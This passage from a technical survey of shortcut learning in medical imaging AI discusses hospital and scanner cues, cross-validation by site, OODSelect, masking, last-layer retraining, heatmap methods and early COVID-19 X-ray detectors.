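| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Comparisons within a column are the fairest, because the networks were tested on the same X-rays. The NIH network scored 0.107 below the local network at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 below the local network at NIH. Shortcuts may not explain all of these gaps, because the hospitals also labelled their X-rays differently. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

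The AUC of 0.931 for the network trained on both systems is misleading, since the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each system separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. At those rates, about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set come from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other X-rays come from NIH. The AUC is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and in nearly three-quarters of those pairs, knowing the hospital is therefore enough to rank the two correctly. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

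To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH's X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

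The researchers then tested whether the pneumonia networks used the link. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
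| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better at the familiar hospitals as the link between hospital and disease grew stronger, but they did not improve in Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the size of the dataset and the overall rate of pneumonia stayed the same. It's less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

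A developer who uses data from a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward X-rays and 32.8% in the emergency department ones. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's scanners stored images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

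### Site signatures in pathology slides

A developer with data from many sites can hold out each one in turn. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, did this with The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. Hospitals differ in how they fix, stain and scan tissue. A network trained to identify the source hospital had an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. After standard corrections for stain colour, the average AUC was still above 0.85 for every cancer type.

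Training a network to recognise cancer may make it encode more strongly which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two networks with the same structure. Features from the one trained on non-medical pictures predicted a slide's source with 70% accuracy, while features from the one trained to classify cancers in the slide collection did so with over 86% accuracy.

Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of cross-validation, in which each part of the data (a fold) takes a turn as the test set for a model trained on the rest. The ordinary kind ignores hospitals. Their version, preserved-site cross-validation, keeps each hospital in a single fold. If hospitals went into folds at random, one fold might receive most of the patients with a rare mutation, so the researchers used quadratic programming to balance the folds. The problem can take this form:

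minimise Σₖ Σ_c [Σₛ *n*(*s*, *c*) *x*(*s*, *k*) − *N*(*c*)/*K*]².

Here *n*(*s*, *c*) is the number of patients at site *s* with outcome *c*, *N*(*c*) is the total number with that outcome, and *K* is the number of folds. The variable *x*(*s*, *k*) is 1 if site *s* goes into fold *k* and 0 otherwise, and each site must go into exactly one fold. The balance was perfect for 32 of 58 outcomes and clearly poor for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where few hospitals had contributed data.

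Testing on hospitals left out of training lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 outcomes that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC on the left-out hospitals and 20 were no longer predictable. Outcomes that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance.

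The errors on one hospital's slides fit this explanation. Among the contributors of breast cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides mistook its patients of European ancestry for patients of African ancestry more often than networks trained without Chicago slides did. This evidence is weak, though, because it includes only three such patients.

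A drop in AUC under preserved-site cross-validation can have causes other than a shortcut. If a real biological link occurs at only one hospital, a model trained without that hospital can't learn it. Some AUCs also fell well below chance, such as 0.404 for a rare gene fusion in one type of lung cancer, which suggests that small numbers of cases or uneven folds distorted them.

### Devices and dates

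Two machines of the same model can also differ enough to provide a cue. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off. They examined four scanners of one model and found differences in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Even after they corrected the images, a network could tell two of the scanners apart with an AUC of 1.0, and with an AUC of 0.98 on patches 3 mm across.

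The researchers then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, using scans of 295 people. They varied the correlation φ between scanner and disease. If two scanners are each used for half the people, and half of all the people are ill, a φ of magnitude 0.5 means 75% of the people on one scanner are ill and 25% on the other. A network trained with this correlation did well when the test data had the same correlation, and steadily worse as it weakened or reversed. A network trained without the correlation did about equally well across all these test sets. Some bias appeared even at a magnitude of 0.25, which could easily arise by chance in a small study.

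The networks were probably prone to use the scanner as a cue because it was much easier to detect than the disease, which they recognised with an AUC of only about 0.77. The two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so part of the difference between them may not occur between identical machines.

Bender and colleagues' approach is useful when there are too few devices to hold one out. The tester draws several test sets from the same data, each with a different link between device and disease, and checks whether the score changes.

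A single device also changes over time, as sensors wear out or software is updated. If researchers scan patients first and healthy volunteers later, a model can use these changes to tell the groups apart. Holding out data from the latest period tests for this shortcut only if both groups appear in every period.

When a test site has both a new laboratory and a new scanner, a drop in the score doesn't show which one caused it. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), a plan for testing a system that grades prostate biopsies, therefore separates three kinds of test data: familiar laboratory and scanner, new laboratory but familiar scanner, and new laboratory and scanner. The developers must freeze the system before they open any of these sets, because repeated adjustments would tune it to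 the held-out sites. Even a fully external test can miss a shortcut if the new data contain the same one, as happened with some COVID-19 detectors.

### Estimating performance at a new site without its data

Many developers have no outside data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate how a model would do at a new site. They train a second model on scrambled data, with the pixels of each X-ray, the time points of each heart recording or the words and letters of each note in random order. A doctor can't read the result, but scrambling preserves overall properties such as the share of dark pixels, which often depend on the equipment. If the second model still predicts the diagnosis, the researchers treat its success as a sign of shortcuts and subtract it:

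*P*(estimate) = *P*(source) − *P*(scrambled) + 0.5.

All the terms are AUCs, so the 0.5 is chance performance. The method resembles the partial-input baselines that auditors use on datasets. The table shows six of the 11 comparisons.

| Data | Own test set | Scrambled | Estimate | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
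| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the ordinary test score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that second figure, and ignoring their direction, the estimates were off by about 0.05. Guessing 0.70 every time would have been off by about 0.06, because the true scores at the new sites all lay between 0.58 and 0.77, though nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.70. The method is therefore better at showing that a score is too high than at predicting the score at a new site.

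In the heart recordings, the formula probably subtracted real medical information as if it were a shortcut. Thickened heart muscle, one of the two diagnoses, often raises voltages, and scrambling preserves their size. More generally, the scrambled model shows what a model could learn from these overall properties, but not how much the original model relied on them. The method can also miss shortcuts that depend on shape, perhaps including chest drains, if they barely change the overall mix of pixels.

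To check that the cues were mostly local, Ong Ly and colleagues tested the scrambled models on scrambled data from the new sites, where the average AUC was 0.52. They also found that combining data from different hospitals doesn't remove the problem. A model trained on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and NIH scored 0.85 on its own test set and 0.69 on CheXpert, lower than the 0.73 for the model trained on MIMIC-CXR alone. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on two systems had the highest AUC in Indiana, so the effect of pooling seems to depend on the data.

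### Accuracy on the line

These failures seem to conflict with a well-known finding about accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data (its home accuracy) against its accuracy on data from elsewhere. After they rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a straight line. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models.

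Most models still did worse on the new data, but models that did better on the original test data usually did better on the new data too. If shortcuts were a serious problem, we would expect the opposite, because models that relied on them more would do better on the original data and worse on the new data. Many researchers therefore took this correlation as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

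Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital left out of training. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same slides and retrained the last layer of existing networks many times, with a penalty that pushed the copies to use different features. Among many of the resulting models, higher accuracy on the training hospitals went with lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only ordinary models trained for the same length of time and mixed all the starting networks together, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They found a similar trade-off on Waterbirds.

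Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test set on which the line holds doesn't change the spurious correlations in a way that would hurt a model, so it can't be used to tell whether the model relies on them.

### OODSelect

Models with higher home accuracy may tend to do better on a new test set overall but worse on a large group of examples within it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding such groups. Suppose three models with home accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% classify ten new images and get five, six and seven right. On four of those images, they get three, two and one right. Home accuracy correlates positively with accuracy on all ten images, but negatively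 with accuracy on those four.

OODSelect searches for a subset of a chosen size *S* that makes this correlation as low as possible. It gives each example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

corr(*a*, *b*(*s*)) + λ(*S* − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ)².

Here *a* lists the models' home accuracies and *b*(*s*) lists their accuracies on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the sum of the weights close to *S*, and λ sets how strictly. The search needs only a record of which models got which examples right, without labels for hospitals, devices or cues.

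The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The new data were 71,433 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 across all the new X-rays and −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 (77%). The table below shows the researchers' more detailed results, which give slightly different figures for both correlations. It also includes two controls: random subsets, and the X-rays that the most models got wrong.

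| X-rays selected | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 25,000 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The random subsets show that a smaller sample doesn't reverse the correlation by itself. The most-misclassified X-rays show that difficulty alone doesn't produce such a strong reversal. The correlation for these X-rays isn't always near zero, although Salaudeen and colleagues say it is.

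As a third control, the researchers split the models, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations. In a stricter version, the test models came from different families of networks than the selection models. The reversal was weaker but remained.

The size of the reversed subset varied widely between datasets. It was 25,000 of 52,823 online comments in a test of toxicity detection, but only 250 of 3,929 sketches in a test of object recognition. The result for slides from one of two held-out hospitals is doubtful, because the correlation in a subset of 60,000 was −0.62 but the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models, was +0.28.

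### Could the search manufacture the subset?

A search has so many ways to choose 55,000 X-rays from 71,433 that it could find a negative correlation even if the models' errors were random. In that case, it would pick X-rays that the better models happened to get wrong. New models' random errors would fall on different X-rays, so the correlation would turn positive again. It stayed negative for the models held out of the search, which rules out this explanation.

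However, the held-out models classified the same X-rays that the search had chosen, so the control doesn't show that the pattern holds for new patients, only for new models. OODSelect has a similar problem to segments made up of a model's failures, because it also picks examples by how models did on them.

A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls. Suppose that, as home accuracy rises, models lose 20 points of accuracy on 5,000 of the selected X-rays and stay the same on the other 50,000. Accuracy on the whole subset then falls by 1.8 points, but the correlation can still be close to −1. So the 77% is not the share of patients for whom better models do worse.

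Wrong labels could produce a reversal without any shortcut. A better model is more likely to give the true answer, which counts as an error if the label is wrong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. One result from OODSelect counts against wrong labels as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general models that answer questions about images and had no specific training on the four collections. On the selected X-rays, the correlation for these models was 0.94. If most of the reversal came from wrong labels, we would expect better models of this kind to do worse on those X-rays too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these models may have seen the public datasets during training.

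The case for a shortcut would be stronger if the selected X-rays had something clear in common. Salaudeen and colleagues call the subsets coherent, but the differences they report are modest. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the X-rays. They also note that subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, but this is unsurprising because the same search chose them all from the same record of errors.

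A better test would set aside some MIMIC-CXR patients before the search. The tester could run OODSelect on the rest, train a classifier to recognise the X-rays it selects, and use that classifier to pick X-rays from the reserved patients without using the models' predictions. If the correlation were still negative in those X-rays, the search could not have created it.

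## Testing whether the suspected cue causes the errors

A classifier that misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain may be relying on drains, but harder cases, scarce training data or wrong labels could produce the same error rate. To tell these causes apart, a tester has to change one of them and see whether the errors change.

### Changing the cue in the input

In the invented chest test, 40 scans showed a collapsed lung and no drain, and the model detected the collapse in 12 of them. Suppose an editor adds a drain to each of the 40 scans without changing the lungs. If the model now detects 34, then 22 of its 28 misses depended on the missing drain. The other six must have another cause, such as a very small collapse. The tester should also add drains to healthy scans, where a model that relies on drains will raise more false alarms.

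In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on a classifier that seemed to recognise horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained on the same pictures, so the edit had not simply spoiled the pictures.

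In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) removed the cue from Waterbirds by putting the birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested on normal images | Tested on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
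| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Birds that are hard to identify and wrong labels would still cause errors on grey backgrounds, so they can't explain most of the errors in the second and third rows. But the network in the last row did about as badly on normal images as the one in the second row, even though it could not have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. Unfamiliar scenery can apparently cause as many errors as a shortcut, so it helps to swap backgrounds as well as remove them. A model that relies on the background should change its answer to match the new background.

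A blank area can also be a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above an image that was harder to classify and made the digit the shortcut. Blacking out the digit may not remove the cue. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat the blank as a 1.

### Hiding the region a doctor would need

A tester with no particular cue in mind can hide the relevant part of the image and see whether the model still works. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions with either the lungs or everything else hidden. Because the outline of a hidden lung still shows its shape, they repeated the test with rectangular masks.

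When rectangles hid the lungs in both training and testing, the AUC for pneumonia was still 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view. Like other partial-input baselines, the hidden-lung test shows that the rest of the image predicts the label, but not that a model trained on complete X-rays uses it. For all five conditions, networks trained on complete X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, which is better evidence that they use the rest of the image.

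Some of this may reflect real signs of disease, because the heart lies outside the lung mask, and so can fluid around the lungs. An image of a lung cut out against a black background also looks unlike anything in the training data. The researchers showed 75 images to a radiology resident, who found only two of the 35 cases in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. This makes it unlikely that the networks were using ordinary signs of disease, though only one person read the images.

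The same test found no such sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 for the whole image and 0.78 for the disc alone. With the disc hidden, it was 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle covered the disc.

But masking can't reveal a cue inside the relevant region. To check for glaucoma, doctors compare the optic disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When Sourget and colleagues slightly widened the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. They suspect that the network uses disc size. The test can't rule out that the network instead reacted to the ring of retina around the disc, which it had never seen in training.

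### Edited images and balanced test sets

Image generators can make edits that look more natural than black patches. Sourget and colleagues describe two methods based on diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. One, by Weng and colleagues, automatically marks the area to change and redraws it. The other, RadEdit, also takes a written instruction and a second area that must stay the same.

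The second area needs protection because a generator trained on scans where drains mostly appear beside collapsed lungs might repair the lung while erasing the drain. The classifier's answer should then change, but the tester would wrongly attribute the change to the drain's removal. A radiologist should check a sample of the edited scans for this.

A tester who doesn't trust edited images can select real ones so that the cue is equally common among patients with and without the disease, as researchers have done in studies of chest drains and hip fractures. However, patients with the cue may still differ from those without it in other ways.

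### Changing how strongly the model encodes the cue

Researchers can't remove a patient's age from an X-ray, so in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary how much a network learns about age and check whether the network's errors change too.

The network has shared layers and two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for age. During training, a multiplier scales the corrections that the age output sends back to the shared layers. A positive multiplier makes those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less strongly. Training with 25 multipliers and five random seeds for each produces 125 networks.

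They then freeze each network's shared layers and train a simple model to predict age from them. For chest X-rays, a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, and always guessing the mean age was off by 13.6 years, so the simple models' average errors should fall between these. To measure how unevenly a network performs across ages, they fit curves to its true-positive and false-positive rates by age and average the absolute slopes. A slope of *s* per year means a change of about e¹⁰ˢ − 1 per decade, or 22% when *s* is 0.02.

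If networks use age as a shortcut, those that predict age less well should have more even error rates. The rank correlation between age-prediction error and the unevenness of error rates should therefore be negative.

| Task | Difference in mean age between classes | Rank correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Same task, link with age strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
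| Same task, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne, from skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The first three rows are what we would expect if the test works. In the acne task, age was strongly linked to the label, the networks encoded it, and performance varied by up to 53% per decade. But the correlation (−0.177) wasn't significant, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause. They suggest that a condition may look different in some patients or that label quality may vary. The acne result is better read as inconclusive, because −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counts as a positive.

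The method also found a shortcut based on race in a detector of enlarged hearts. Networks that encoded race more strongly had error rates that differed more between racial groups (correlation 0.469), and some of the fairer networks diagnosed as well as the original.

Age can be a legitimate clue to disease, so Brown and colleagues count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes errors more uneven without much improving the diagnosis. The test assumes that the multiplier changes little besides the encoding of age. This is doubtful at the multiplier's extreme values, because suppressing the encoding of age also lowered the overall AUC for fluid around the lungs. They excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8. Their test shows whether a training procedure tends to produce the shortcut, but not how many of a particular model's errors the shortcut causes.

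### Refitting only the last layer

Another intervention takes less compute because it replaces only the network's last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the other layers and fit a new last layer on a small held-out dataset in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The network still computes the same features but combines them differently.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
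|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting the last layer removed most of the worst group's errors on Waterbirds and CelebA. The frozen layers must therefore have encoded the core features already, and the old last layer had given them too little weight. The refit could not have helped this much if the training data had contained too few examples to learn those features, or if the test labels were wrong. The gains on the two text datasets were smaller, so other causes may explain more of the errors there.

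However, a refit can improve a group's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, refitted the last layer of a network that classifies skin lesions, using data in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Among lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant ones and fell from 94.3% to 77.7% on benign ones. Before the refit, the network had done about as well on malignant lesions with an added patch (65.0%), so the patches are very unlikely to have caused its misses. The likelier cause is the balance of labels. The training data had more than seven benign lesions for every malignant one and the refitting data had equal numbers, so the new layer predicts "malignant" more often.

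A shift towards one label can't explain the Waterbirds results from Le and colleagues. Such a shift would have helped both groups with that label and hurt the other two. Instead, accuracy rose in both conflicting groups, from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water, and fell slightly in both aligned groups. A useful control is a second refit on data that balance the labels but keep them correlated with the cue. Any further improvement from also balancing the cue is evidence of a shortcut.

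A failed last-layer refit is harder to interpret, because the network may still have detected the core feature in an earlier layer. In the stacked images, Kirichenko and colleagues could usually recover the core feature from the frozen layers, even when the network had relied entirely on the digit. They could not when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower half showed a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to classify than a digit. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by refitting on features from all the layers.

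The refit also needs labels for the cue. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) avoids this by looking for features shared by examples that belong to different classes but get the same prediction from the model. It then refits the last layer so that those features no longer predict the label. This may repair a model without anyone naming the cue, but it is a weaker test, because examples of two classes can also share features when the classes look alike.

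### Balancing the wrong groups

A repair may fail because the tester balanced the wrong groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built datasets modelled on the case where chest drains produced a performance gap between men and women. In their X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lungs and the cue is a pacemaker. The cue matches the label in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other, so a model that relies on pacemakers performs differently for men and women.

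Balancing the sexes can't remove the shortcut, because the share of aligned examples stays between 80% and 95% however the sexes are weighted. Balancing the four combinations of label and cue lowers that share to 50%.

The table shows results for two training methods that give more weight to groups that are rare or that the model handles poorly. It compares accuracy between the two values of the second attribute, which is sex in the X-ray data.

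| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, label and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Across four datasets and four training methods, using the second attribute alone lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments and made no difference in four. A gap between men and women therefore doesn't justify grouping by sex to repair the model, and if such a repair fails, the model may still rely on a shortcut that affects the sexes unequally.

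Alloula and colleagues also tried random groups, which generally made performance worse. Random groups are a good control because an improvement that appears only with groups based on the suspected cue is unlikely to come from the method alone. The cue labels don't need to be perfect, since the two reweighting methods lost little performance when up to 10% of the group labels were wrong.

### Encoded or used

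The usual way to check whether a model's embeddings contain the cue is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the cue from the embeddings. A probe can't replace these experiments, because even if it succeeds, the model's answers may not depend on the cue.

Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The performance difference per decade of age was 1.6% for networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the strengthened link. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for gender in CelebA. A probe recovered gender with an AUC of 0.982 from a ResNet-50 trained on data where hair colour almost always matched gender, and with an AUC of 0.972 from one trained on nearly balanced data, but the second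 network had a much higher worst-group accuracy.

A failed probe doesn't rule out that a model uses the cue. A model can't use a cue it doesn't encode, but most probes are linear, and a network can encode a cue in a form that a linear probe misses.

### Heatmaps and their clusters

A heatmap comes closer to showing what a model uses, because it marks the pixels that contributed to a particular answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues make theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for its answer and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it:

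*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

Here *R*ⱼ is the share that neuron *j* has received, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what neuron *i* contributed to neuron *j*. If a neuron has a share of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, those inputs receive shares of 1.5 and 0.5. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that individual heatmaps can't show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It makes heatmaps for all the images in a class, shrinks them to a common size, and groups similar ones with spectral clustering. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues computed during the clustering indicate how many distinct groups there are. A person then looks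 at a few images from each group.

For horses, SpRAy found four groups. The classifier had focused on a horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had not used the tag. The developers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network used plain blue padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed the shortcut by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

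That last step is necessary because a heatmap shows which parts of an image affect a model's answer, but not which features of those parts the model uses. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which hides parts of an image and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting change in the answer among them. In the glaucoma images, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but the network could have been using the disc's size. In the chest X-rays, it highlighted some pacemakers, an understandable cue for heart disease, but also areas at the image's edge with nothing obvious in them. A heatmap may not show a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's noise.

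### OSCAR

Achara and colleagues built a statistical test on heatmaps, called OSCAR. It compares the model under test with two others, one trained on the same task with balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. OSCAR divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by average importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the images to produce one ranking per model.

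If the tested model uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's more than the balanced model's ranking can explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation:

*r* = (*r*_TA − *r*_TB *r*_AB) / √[(1 − *r*_TB²)(1 − *r*_AB²)],

where T is the tested model, A the attribute model and B the balanced one. If *r*_TA is 0.8, *r*_TB is 0.5 and *r*_AB is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76.

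For models trained on heavily biased data, it was between 0.76 and 0.97 on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. It fell as the researchers added conflicting examples, towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for faces. These results are encouraging, and the method works even when people can't see the cue. But in the face and X-ray data, only 0.5% of the training examples conflicted with the cue, so most real shortcuts would be weaker.

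OSCAR also requires aligned images, so that a region shows the same thing in each, and a balanced model that relies little on the attribute. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions in a heatmap tend to have similar values, so the resulting *p*-values are probably too small. Two models can also rank the same regions highly while using different features in them. An intervention gives better evidence than the correlation, and when Achara and colleagues weakened the regions that OSCAR had identified, worst-group accuracy improved.

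### Running many detectors together

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) packaged more than 20 detection methods in one program and compared 13 that need only embeddings, labels and attributes such as sex. The program counts how many methods flag a shortcut. On artificial data with no shortcut, requiring flags from at least seven of 12 methods gave no false alarms, even though three of the methods raised a flag every time.

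Those three methods inflate the counts on real data. For sex in CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods raised a flag, depending on the network that produced the embeddings. Without the three, three to five of the remaining ten did. Cajas and colleagues recommend the lower counts and state that a flag shows a risk, not that a model relies on the attribute. Adding more methods that detect encoding still wouldn't show that the model relies on the attribute.

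The detectors' results differed most clearly for race. Probes detected sex in most of the embeddings but never race, while clustering and some fairness measures flagged both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a less linear form. If so, an audit that used only linear probes would miss it.

False alarms may explain part of the disagreement. A fourth method, based on frequencies, also flagged everything on artificial data with 512 dimensions, and these embeddings have more dimensions than that. Without the four unreliable methods, only clustering still flags race for three of the four networks tested on MIMIC-CXR. For every network, the flags for age were also identical to those for race, which seems more likely to reflect the detectors' thresholds than a real similarity between the two attributes.

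## Documented failures on new patients

### COVID-19 and the source of the X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that their networks could detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. The groups had usually taken the COVID-19 cases from one source and the patients without the disease from another, so any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe this as nearly "worst-case confounding".

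To find out what networks learn when they are trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, researchers trained their own on similar data. The first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with 408 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, which came from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The second came from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

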